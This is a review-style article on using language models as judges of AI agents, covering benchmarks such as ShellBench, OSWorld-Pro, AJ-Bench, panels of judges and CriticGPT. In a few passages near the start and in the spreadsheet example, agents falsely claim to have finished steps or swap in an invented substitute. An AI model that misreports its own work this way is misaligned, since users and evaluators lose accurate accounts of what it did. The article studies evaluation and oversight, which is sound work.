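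The judges often treated what the agent wrote about its own work as true. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. It put the right cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then claimed to have applied it, which the judge repeated as fact.

Giving the judge more information didn't reliably help. A GPT-4o mini judge had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot of the final page, 61.5% with a text description of the page's structure, and 62.1% with both. Only about 7% of its warnings about unintended side effects were right. The judges tested were models from 2024 and early 2025, and Sol's results suggest that newer judges are less likely to mistake failure for success.

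### Judges that gather their own evidence

If the record doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, the judge can check for itself, for example by opening a file, querying a database or running the code. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this kind of judge, which bases its verdict on the results of its checks, with an ordinary judge, which decides from the text in its prompt. According to *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), researchers first tried such a judge, which checked each requirement separately, on 55 software-development tasks.

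Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, measured how much the access helps. They collected 516 labelled trajectories from web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, which the judge could then explore with tools. With tools, GPT-5 mini's F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4 and DeepSeek V3.2's from 64.5 to 77.3.

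The gains were largest for slide presentations, at 31 and 25 points, and smallest for databases, at 2 and 6 points. A judge can learn little about the finished slide from a list of clicks, but a log of database commands may already contain most of what the judge needs.

The scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every episode would have an F1 of about 67 for successes on a set split evenly between successes and failures, as parts of this one are. Although Shi and colleagues write that their judges beat the best ordinary ones, Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, more than GPT-5 mini scored with them. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped, but more reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high.

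Other benchmarks set rules for what counts as evidence. The grader in *Claw-Eval* (2026) uses the trajectory, a snapshot of the files, and logs of the requests that outside services received, so it doesn't rely on the agent's account. *Claw-Eval* adds the reference answers to the agent's workspace only after the agent has stopped, so the agent can't read them. In *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026), the judge must list the files it inspected and fail a criterion if it can't find enough evidence. That rule guards against the leniency of Im's weaker judges, but an agent can also fail because the judge looked in the wrong folder.

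If no customer asks for a forbidden cancellation, no record can show whether the agent would refuse it. To avoid this problem, the judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) joins the simulated world as another character, creates the situation being tested, and observes what the agent does over the following turns.

### Narrow criteria in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) combines file inspection with narrow criteria like those in HealthBench. It gives agents 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant for a group from a folder of emails, schedules and outdated listings. For 90 of the tasks, the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, opens the files the agent created or changed and checks one criterion at a time, without access to the reference answer.

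Human annotators graded a sample of the same criteria without knowing the judge's verdicts. On the 278 decisions with a human verdict, they agreed with the judge 89.9% of the time, with a κ of 0.75. That κ is far above any judge's in the MT-Bench re-test, but the model, the tasks and the type of question also differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the criteria alone.

Agreement was weaker on safety criteria, such as not revealing private information in an email, where a mistake could do the most harm. The annotators confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes on these criteria but only 10 of its 17 fails. The researchers had deliberately sampled both passes and fails, but across all runs the judge passed 94% of the safety criteria. If the sample's error rates held across all runs, the judge would catch only about half of the real safety failures. That estimate is very rough because it depends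 on just three wrong passes.

A high κ on single criteria also doesn't guarantee correct verdicts on whole tasks. An agent passes a task only if it meets every criterion, and a typical task has seven or eight. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that an agent has met, and its errors are independent, it will fail about a fifth of perfect submissions. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole submissions, but they did have the judge grade 40 unchanged submissions repeatedly. Six got both a pass and a fail.

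All-or-nothing grading can also hide why an attempt failed. In the restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right place, but only 152 passed. 331 attempts failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on, so they got the same grade as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant.

### What a judge must be shown

Finding more evidence helps only if it is the right evidence. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on text instead of agents. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that its sources didn't say. The judge found nothing wrong in three runs when it saw only this answer, but when it also saw the sources, it pointed to the passage that gave a price per square foot.

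Three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold assessed a set of claims with human labels. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

With only the most relevant 11% of the source, the judges found 98% as many errors as with the full text. Hiding the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors they found by 2 to 5 points. Giving them a correct reference summary along with a news article made them worse, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference without being wrong. The researchers work for a company, Hosho. Most of the quantitative predictions they had made from their theory failed, which they report openly.

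This is compatible with Im's experiment, where giving the judge the missing policy didn't help, because a policy is harder to use than a source text. The judge could already see the cancellation in the list of tool calls. To decide whether it was allowed, the judge has to find the relevant clause, work out which facts about the booking matter, find those facts in the tool results, and apply the clause to them. A judge with database access could look up missing facts about the booking, but it would still have to apply the right clause.

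For future work, Im proposes turning each policy clause into a separate check on the trajectory. For the cancellation, a judge or a program would get one clause and the booking details, and decide only whether the clause allowed it. Im did not test this, and somebody would first have to settle the ambiguous clauses on which the two annotators disagreed.

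## OSWorld-Pro: grading an agent step by step

All-or-nothing grading, as in ShellBench, doesn't show how far an agent got or why it failed. Grading each step can show where the agent went wrong and what to fix, and can give it credit for the stages it completed.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a benchmark built on such verdicts. It is modelled on OSWorld, in which agents operate a Linux desktop using screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, and a program checks the files they leave behind. OSWorld-Pro has 305 tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro split each task into subgoals, nine on average, and people corrected the lists. The agent has to complete the subgoals in order.

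### Four labels for each step

The researchers' 25 annotators and reviewers worked through recorded runs with an average of 55 steps. For each step, they saw the screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action, and answered four questions:

- **Target:** which subgoal is the agent working on?
- **Feasibility:** can the agent complete that subgoal in this environment? The answer is no if, for example, a required file doesn't exist.
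- **Progress:** did the step visibly advance the subgoal? An attempt isn't enough, and checking earlier work usually doesn't count.
- **Completion:** did this step finish the subgoal for the first time?

If a subgoal isn't feasible, the answers to the last two questions are automatically no. An annotator needed 5 to 20 hours per task. A reviewer then labelled the same run without seeing the annotator's labels, and the two compared their answers. The project took more than 5,000 person-hours.

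### Two agents that fail the same check

Suppose a user asks an agent to (1) open a budget spreadsheet, (2) put the sum of cells B2 to B9 in B10, (3) export the sheet as a PDF and (4) copy the PDF to a USB drive called Backup. The computer has no such drive. One agent's run might look like this:

| Step | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 1. Opens the spreadsheet | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
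| 2. Enters a sum in B10 but leaves out B9 | 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3. Corrects the sum | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4. Exports the sheet as a PDF | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5. Looks for the Backup drive | 4 | no | no | no |
| 6. Creates a folder called Backup and copies the PDF there | 4 | no | no | no |

The annotators' guidelines settle step 6, because a substitute makes the original subgoal feasible only if it is a valid replacement. Step 2 is less clear, because someone could argue that a wrong sum isn't progress. Wang and colleagues mention a similar problem with code that adds a feature but also a bug.

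A second agent opens the spreadsheet, then spends five steps clicking next to cell B10 without hitting it. A program that looks for the PDF on the drive would fail both agents, even though the first completed all three feasible subgoals and the second completed only one. The first agent's developer should teach it to report a missing drive instead of inventing a replacement, and the second agent's developer should work on clicking.

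OSWorld-Pro counts a task as passed if the agent completes every feasible subgoal, so the first agent would pass. That seems generous if the agent told the user that the PDF was on the drive.

Real agents with similar scores also differ in how many steps they take. Claude Opus 5 passed 75.7% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 76.4%, but Sonnet used an average of 109 steps per task and Opus used 76. When a subgoal wasn't feasible, Sonnet spent about 40 steps on it and Opus fewer than 10. The labels can also help identify a specific weakness. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks made progress, compared with 78% of its keyboard actions.

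### How well the judge labels the steps

These results come from an LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, because hand-labelling every new agent's runs would take too long. Wang and colleagues first asked the judge about each combination of step and subgoal separately, which could take thousands of requests per run. They then went through the steps in order and gave the judge the subgoals it had already assigned, but this was slow. In the final version, the judge receives the whole run in one request and returns all the labels at once.

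The table compares two LLM judges, each at its highest reasoning setting, with a second human rater. The first four rows show macro F1, which gives equal weight to the yes and no verdicts.

| | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Step: target | 98.4 | 97.0 | 97.7 |
| Step: feasibility | 91.6 | 61.9 | 58.9 |
| Step: progress | 94.1 | 74.7 | 52.8 |
| Step: completion | 97.6 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
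| Subgoals with the correct final status | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.2% |
| Task: 100 minus the average error in the share of subgoals completed | 96.0 | 93.0 | 89.6 |

Sol is nearly as good as a person at recognizing completed subgoals. The step-level completion score slightly overstates its ability, since it includes only steps where the judge's progress label was already right. The subgoal score is almost as high and doesn't seem to have this restriction. The human scores may also be slightly too high, because the annotators may have already revised their labels after the reviewers' comments.

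Labelling all the tasks cost about $250 with Sol, or 82 cents per task, and about $15 with the much smaller Luna. A developer who only wants to count completed subgoals might therefore choose Luna. But its progress labels are hardly better than guesses, so they can't show which steps were wasted.

Both judges are poor at recognizing infeasible subgoals. The annotators answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time, but Sol did so only 5.1% of the time, so it missed at least two-thirds of the cases they marked infeasible. More reasoning made Sol less likely to give this answer, which it gave 9.7% of the time with reasoning switched off.

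Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility and progress are more subjective than the other labels. For example, an option may seem to be missing until the agent opens the right submenu. Subjectivity can't be the whole explanation, because a second person agreed with the annotators much more often than Sol did. The published prompt may also contribute. It includes questions about whether each subgoal is feasible and whether the agent is making progress, but it omits the annotators' definitions, including the rules on substitutes and on checking earlier work. It would be easy to test whether adding them improves agreement.

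Sol also judged its own runs and ranked itself behind four Claude models. Wang and colleagues say this eased their concern about self-preference, but it is weak evidence because an unbiased judge might have ranked Sol even lower.

### Judging single screenshots

The judge in OSWorld-Pro reads the whole run before labeling single steps. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the judge can't read the whole run. Its agents used a simulated iPhone for tasks such as matching a food order to its bank charge. Four annotators graded 128 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, marking each run as a success or failure and checking it against a list of criteria.

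One LLM judge read each run in full. Another saw one screenshot at a time, along with the agent's action and reasoning, and listed the criteria that were now met. A criterion counted as met for the whole run if the second judge listed it at any step.

| Cohen's κ with the annotators | Whole run | Single screenshots |
|---|---:|---:|
| Success or failure | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Single criteria | 0.69 | 0.51 |

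The single-screenshot judge was too lenient, wrongly accepting 188 criteria, compared with 79 for the judge that read the whole run. The scoring rule makes such errors likely, because every screenshot gives the judge another chance to accept a criterion by mistake. If the chance of a mistake were 1% at each step, independent of the other steps, the judge would wrongly accept an unmet criterion in about 29% of 34-step runs. Under this rule, a criterion also still counts as met if the agent later undoes its work.

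So the result is an argument for showing the judge the rest of the run when it labels a step, not against feedback on steps.

### Naming the type of error

Labels such as "no progress" locate a problem but don't describe it. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort the errors in failed runs into 17 types, such as faulty reasoning, repetitive cycles and ignoring a tool's output. The runs came from three models answering questions, mostly in math and science, with and without agent software.

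Two people separately labelled 42 of the failed runs. Their κ with each other was 0.47 (95% interval 0.39 to 0.55), and the model's average κ with them was 0.54 (0.47 to 0.60). The intervals overlap, so this doesn't show that the model labels errors better than a person. The model also agreed more with one annotator (91.5% of the labels) than with the other (84.5%), while the annotators agreed with each other on 86.8%.

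In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, with a separate prompt for each of six dimensions of an agent's work. The table below compares the judge's scores with human scores on 59 runs by a research agent. The last column shows how consistent the scores from each judge prompt were when the judging was run five times, measured by Krippendorff's α.

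| Dimension | Same score on a three-point scale | Correlation with people | Repeatability (α) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Logical consistency | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Choice of tools | 86.8% | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Following the plan | 86.4% | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Use of tools | 72.5% | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Quality of the plan | 69.5% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Efficiency | 35.6% | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The efficiency judge was the most repeatable of the six, but it gave the same score as people only about a third of the time. Jia and colleagues think it sometimes deducted points for errors unrelated to efficiency.

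Together, the six judges found 267 of the 281 errors that experts had marked in these runs, and correctly located 241. A single judge with a general prompt found at most 154 and located at most 138. Asking narrower questions probably helped, but using six judges also gives more chances both to find each error and to raise a false alarm. Only 37% of the plan-quality judge's flags matched an error the experts had assigned to that dimension, compared with 88% for the tool-use judge. Some of the unmatched flags were real errors that the experts had missed, so the judges' true precision is probably higher.

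### Why the agreement figures are hard to compare

The annotators in AlphaDiana agreed on 87% of labels (κ = 0.47), and the whole-run judge in iOSWorld agreed with people on 89% of tasks (κ = 0.77). The κ values differ more than the agreement rates because chance agreement is higher in AlphaDiana. It is about 75% there, since most of the 17 error types are absent from most runs, but only about 52% in iOSWorld, where about 40% of tasks were successes. Chance agreement is even higher for the completion labels in OSWorld-Pro, because only 10.6% of steps complete a subgoal.

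κ was lower for single criteria (0.69) than for whole tasks (0.77), mainly because the judge disagreed with people more often on criteria (13.5% compared with 11%). Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to base rates, but these account for only about 0.03 of it. Since 67% of the criteria were met, chance agreement was about 56%, not much above the 52% for tasks. The judge made no errors on whether the agent had tapped or selected something, but erred about 15% of the time on whether the agent had reported information correctly.

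Some labels are also harder for people to assign than others. Sol's macro F1 of 74.7 for progress corresponds to a κ of roughly 0.49, close to the 0.54 for error types in AlphaDiana. But two people reached a κ of 0.87 on progress and only 0.47 on error types. A better judge could therefore agree with people much more often on progress, but it might not on error types because those labels are so uncertain.

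A judge's measured reliability can change with the agent it grades, even when the criteria stay the same. When Jang and colleagues checked their judge on 32 runs by Gemini 3 Flash, κ was 0.49 instead of 0.77. The sample was small, but a developer who switches to a new agent should check the judge again.

### Finding the cause of a failure

In the invented spreadsheet run, the agent's first error was leaving B9 out of the sum. It corrected this in the next step, so the error didn't cause the missing PDF. If the agent hadn't noticed, the wrong total would have ended up in the PDF, and a judge that looked only at the export step would have missed the error.

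Studies treat corrected errors differently. OSWorld-Pro marks the subgoal as complete at step 3, and the final status doesn't show the mistake. In AlphaDiana, a later correction doesn't remove an error label. Zhou and colleagues state that their error categories are "not root-cause attributions". Of the failed runs they labelled, 83% contained a reasoning error and 67% a repetitive cycle. They didn't label successful runs, so it's unclear whether these errors are more common when an agent fails.

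Jia and colleagues asked annotators to sort errors by root cause, but the average error fell under about two of the six dimensions. For example, an agent that chooses the wrong tool may also be departing from its plan and wasting time. These labels can help a developer narrow down the cause, but the developer still has to decide what to change.

A better way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the agent again. Zhou and colleagues removed the tools and the instructions for using them from an agent that combined the model Kimi K2.6 with the software OpenCode. On 30 competition math problems with four attempts each, the number of correct answers rose from 104 to 116. The tools or their instructions had apparently lowered the agent's score, although the experiment can't separate their effects. To test a single step, a developer could correct it and let the agent continue from there.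 The developer would need to repeat this several times, because an agent may succeed or fail by luck.

Long records make grading harder. A request to the judge in OSWorld-Pro can contain hundreds of screenshots and take up 500 megabytes. Wang and colleagues got such requests to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Claude, Gemini and open models returned errors about request size, image count or text length, so a developer can't simply repeat the grading with another company's judge.

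Jia and colleagues also found that many of their records were too long for the judge, so they removed duplicate messages, which loses little information. Splitting a record into pieces is riskier, because the step that caused a failure and the step where it becomes visible may end up in different pieces.

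## Panels of judges: how many independent opinions they give

Any single LLM judge makes mistakes, so developers often have several models grade the same output and take the majority verdict. They hope the models will err on different outputs, so that the majority is right even when some models are wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is right more often than wrong and errs independently of the others.

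Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority of three judges is right 89.6% of the time, and a majority of nine 98%. But if all nine make the same mistakes, the panel is still right only 80% of the time and costs nine times as much as one judge.

### Nine judges, about two votes

A formula from survey statistics shows where a real panel lies between these extremes:

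n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

A panel's number of effective votes, n_eff, is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as the panel's. It depends on the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ. To calculate ρ, researchers score each judge 1 on every item it got wrong and 0 on every item it got right, correlate the scores of each pair of judges, and average the results. If ρ is 0, n_eff equals k, and if ρ is 1, n_eff equals 1. Adding judges with the same ρ cannot raise n_eff above 1/ρ.

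Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The sentences came from ChaosNLI, a collection in which 100 people had labelled every item, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. On 1,000 items from one part of the collection, MNLI, the mean error correlation was 0.391:

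n_eff = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At the same correlation, five judges would give 1.95 effective votes and an unlimited number would give 2.56.

The raw counts also show that the judges' errors were not independent. All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Their individual error rates ranged from 28% to 36%. If they had erred independently, all nine would have been right on about 29 items, and there would almost certainly have been no item that all nine got wrong. When all nine chose the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

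The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other parts of ChaosNLI and on RewardBench, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. But a developer needs correct labels to tell which judge is best, and the panel beat the average judge, which was right 67.5% of the time on MNLI.

Giving better judges more weight hardly helped. Kohli weighted the votes by each judge's accuracy, which raised the panel's score on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. Another method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes alone, lowered it to 70.7%. If most of the judges make the same mistake, there are few correct votes to weight more heavily.

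### Why judges err together

Some items are hard for everyone, which raises ρ even if the judges share no flaw. For comparison, Kohli drew ten human labels per item at random. On MNLI, the ten labels gave only 5.8 effective votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.08, although the people had not influenced each other. On AlphaNLI, where the task is to pick the more plausible of two explanations, the human correlation was about 0.16. The models' correlations were 0.39 on MNLI and 0.33 on AlphaNLI. On this rough comparison, ambiguous items account for between a fifth and a half of the models' correlation.

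Using models from different companies makes the judges only slightly more independent. In the nine-judge panel, the average correlation between two models from the same family was only 0.047 higher than between two models from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Rewording the prompt or reordering the labels changed almost nothing. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered n_eff to 1.94.

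A panel of different models is a better choice than one model with different prompts. In *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Amazon used seven models, with three prompts each, to check whether product descriptions supported a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. Three models sharing a prompt reached 91.8% accuracy, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%.

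In the same study, a panel with few effective votes was still useful. The 21 set-ups had an error correlation of 0.36, so they gave about 2.6 effective votes. But their majority matched the final labels 95.0% of the time, and no single set-up did better. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers accepted most labels without human review when the majority agreed with the program that had generated them. An expert then checked 400 of those cases and overturned 12 labels, but none in the 100 cases where the set-ups were unanimous. Unanimity was therefore a better sign of a correct label here than on MNLI, probably because a product description usually makes the answer clear.

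### Stronger judges share more of their errors

Kohli's judges are no longer the best available, and newer ones are not more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared several panels on the same 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | ρ | n_eff | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
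| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The panel with the fewest effective votes (n_eff) was also the most accurate. Adding five small models to the six strong ones doubled the effective votes but raised the majority's accuracy by only 1.5 points, leaving it below that of a panel of just the three strongest judges. A developer who chose among these panels by highest n_eff alone would therefore pick a less accurate one.

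Wrong labels in the benchmark could explain some of the high correlation. If 2% of the labels are wrong, good judges will all be marked wrong on those pairs, which would account for a quarter of the errors of a judge with an 8% error rate. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed ρ, but they report this test only for the small models, whose many real errors would hide the effect.

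Correlated errors can also make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. Ten judges grading 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but these votes are not independent. In one part of RewardBench, a test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of simulated comparisons, while a test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. Developers can avoid this error by combining the votes on each pair into one result before running the test.

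Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few judges. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found only a small reduction in bias after the third judge. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), which used votes from chatbot users, the majority vote of five judges did not beat the best single judge. *VoirDire* (2026) reports that larger panels did better on 11 of 12 datasets, with accuracy gains of 5.5 to 10 points on the yes/no and preference tasks. However, its smallest panels had only two judges, so much of that gain may have come from the first few judges added, and the study used its own method of combining the votes.

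Letting the judges discuss a case can make them even less independent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of LLM judges deliberated after watching a debate. In three-judge panels that used a single model, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.6% for those in the majority. Deliberation raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven-judge panels that used a single model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that may be noise.

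### Thirty-two judges and the spread of human labels

So far, each item has had one correct label, and every other answer has counted as an error. But ChaosNLI contains ties, such as 49 people choosing "neutral", 49 "contradiction" and 2 "entailment" (the second sentence follows from the first). The dataset still gives such an item a single label, which depends on the order in which a program happened to store the counts. A judge that chooses the other tied label is marked wrong, as are the 49 people who chose it.

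In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) instead used the full spread of human labels as the target. They gave the three ChaosNLI tasks to 32 models from ten companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and compared the judges' vote shares with the human vote shares on each item.

Suppose 60 of 100 people choose entailment, 30 neutral and 10 contradiction, while all 32 judges choose entailment. Every judge is right when scored against the most common human label. The panel's shares are 100%, 0% and 0%, so their squared distance from the human shares is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The expected squared distance for one randomly chosen person is 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, and for m people it is 0.54/m. This equals 0.26 when m is about 2.1, so the 32 judges match the human shares about as closely as two randomly chosen people would.

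Averaged over 1,000 items per task, the panel of 32 had these effective sizes:

| What counts | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Errors against the most common label | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
| Closeness to the spread of human labels | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| Variety of the judges' deviations from that spread | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |

The top row comes from the formula for n_eff. The other two rows give the number of randomly chosen people needed to match the panel.

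The numbers differ because each measure leaves something out. If the most common label is entailment, and one judge chooses neutral while another chooses contradiction, the top row counts both as the same error. The bottom row counts them as different answers but doesn't measure how far the judges are from the human labels, so a panel can get a high figure by being wrong in many different ways. The middle row is the most useful one for a developer who wants to know how divided users would be.

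More judges of the same kind would hardly help with that. Li and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number would raise the values in the middle row only to 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66, assuming the new judges resembled the current ones. On 1,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity, a slightly different set of 32 judges was equivalent to only about 1.5 people by this measure.

### What a majority vote erases

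How much human raters disagree can matter for a decision. Suppose 95% of customers find one reply polite and 55% find another polite. A majority vote labels both "polite", and a developer who keeps only that label can't see that almost half of the customers didn't find the second one polite. If a new version of the model replaced many replies of the first kind with replies of the second, the share labelled polite would not change.

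Some disagreement is uninformative because people misread instructions or click the wrong button. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that disagreement about what one sentence implies about another has reproducible patterns, which random slips would not produce. One label per item isn't enough to tell mistakes from real differences in judgment. A developer who suspects that an item has no single right answer needs several people to label it, and should keep the vote shares.

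LLM panels match people least well on the items that people disagree about most. Kohli measured what fraction of the votes would have to move for the nine judges' vote shares to match the human ones. It was 19% in the third of items on which people agreed most, but 35% in the third on which they agreed least. Some mismatch is unavoidable with only nine votes, especially when people are divided. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 were in the most divided third, and on average 35% of the people had chosen the panel's answer.

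Measuring the spread takes many human labels per item. When Li and colleagues used five labels per item instead of 100, the measured variety of the judges' deviations on MNLI fell from 4.24 to 3.35. The error in the estimated share of people choosing each label was the same for every judge, which made the judges look more alike than they were. Most of the studies in the earlier sections collected fewer than five labels per item.

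### Replacing a strong judge with a weaker one

If two strong judges make nearly the same mistakes, the second adds little, and a weaker judge that makes different mistakes may be more useful. Suppose three judges are each right 90% of the time and always err together. Their majority vote is also right 90% of the time. Replacing two of them with judges that are right only 80% of the time but err independently raises the majority's accuracy to 92.8%, because the two weaker judges can outvote the strong one when it is wrong.

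To find such replacements, Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 models for each task and tried every way of replacing one or two of them with others from the 32. On SNLI, the top five included Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate judge, and Qwen3.8-max, the fourth most accurate. Replacing these two with Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, which ranked 30th and 32nd, raised the majority's accuracy by 0.25 points. The panel's variety measure rose by 56%, and by the closeness measure the panel was equivalent to 31% more people than before.

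Across four datasets and both panel sizes, the replacements that most increased variety without lowering accuracy raised variety by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers chose each panel from thousands of candidates using the same items they tested it on, so accuracy gains this small could be luck. It is safer to conclude that a developer can replace a redundant strong judge with little or no loss of accuracy and get a better picture of how people's opinions vary.

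The weaker judge still has to be reasonably good. On SNLI, the 32 models' accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%, so even the least accurate was far better than chance.

### When all the judges are lenient

Voting can also fail because the judges share a bias. Jain and colleagues at the National University of Singapore tested 14 judges on feedback given to students about their programs. The judges tended to be lenient, and most caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback, such as a wrong fix or a comment on code that wasn't in the student's program.

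On invalid feedback, such a judge is wrong more often than right, so by Condorcet's argument, adding independent judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If 14 independent judges each caught 25% of it, a panel that accepted an item when at least eight of them called it valid would catch only about 4%. The real majority caught 19.2%, because some mistakes were obvious enough for many judges to notice at once. This correlation between the judges made the majority vote better, though still poor.

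A minority veto requires fewer objections to reject an item than a majority vote does. Jain and colleagues marked an item as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges objected, which caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The same rule would have caught nearly half of the invalid feedback if the judges had been independent, but they often missed the same mistakes. Between 26% and 29% of the invalid feedback (the paper gives both figures) got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught it.

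Missing verdicts also affect the veto much less than the majority rule. About 9.7% of the judges' verdicts were unusable, often because a judge had garbled the feedback it was grading. Under the majority rule, an item needed eight votes to pass, so a missing verdict counted against it. Estimates of how much of a model's feedback was valid were off by up to 14.8 percentage points under this rule, and by up to 4.8 after the researchers repaired most of the missing verdicts. The veto counts only actual objections, and its largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points.

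That small error can make the individual verdicts look more accurate than they are. Suppose a model writes 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 925 are valid, roughly the average in the study. At the veto's rates, the panel accepts 883 valid and 52 invalid pieces, so it estimates that 93.5% are valid, only one point too high. But 42 of the 65 pieces it rejects are valid. The estimate is close because these 42 wrong rejections nearly offset the 52 wrong acceptances. If only 700 pieces were valid and the rates stayed the same, the estimate would be about 88% instead of 70%.

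The threshold of four objections suits this panel but may not suit others. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), seven judges checked whether code was correct, and several of them were too strict. The panel rejected 33.7% of the correct code when the vote was close and 7.5% when it was clear. A veto would turn more of those close votes into rejections. But the panel also passed 53.6% of the wrong code in close votes and 39.1% in clear ones, so it was not consistently strict.

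Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the threshold, and they also used such labels to correct for the judges' errors. People had labelled all the feedback from six of the models. The researchers used some of these sets to estimate how often each judge accepted valid and invalid feedback, then calculated how much of a new model's feedback would have to be valid to produce the pass rates they observed. Without any human labels, this method was off by up to 15.8 points. With one labelled set, it was about as accurate as the best veto, and with five, the error fell to 1.2 points.

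The last figure is not fully comparable with the veto's 2.8 points, because using five sets for calibration left only one for testing, whereas the veto's figure is its worst result on all six. The labelled sets were small only compared with everything the judges graded. Each contained roughly 900 to 1,200 pieces of feedback, so people had to check about 5,000 pieces to label five sets.

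## CriticGPT: human reviewers who work with a model's critique

A person and a model can also grade the same output together. Usually the model points out problems or proposes a verdict, and the person decides. Ideally, the model finds problems the person would miss, and the person rejects the model's false alarms. The best-known test of this approach used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained in 2024 to find mistakes in ChatGPT's code.

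OpenAI wanted this help because ChatGPT learned partly from human ratings. People compared its answers, and training pushed the model towards the kind they preferred. If the raters missed a bug, training could reward the model for writing it.

### Training on inserted bugs

CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, then writes comments attached to quoted passages. Training it on human ratings is difficult, because a person who has missed a bug can't mark a critique down for missing it too. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid contractors to put subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked three model critiques of the code alongside their own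 description.

The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that this model scored highly. In use, CriticGPT wrote 28 candidate critiques, and a program picked the one with the highest total of predicted score plus a bonus for each comment. With a larger bonus, the critiques caught more bugs but also invented more bugs that weren't there.

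### People, the critic and both together

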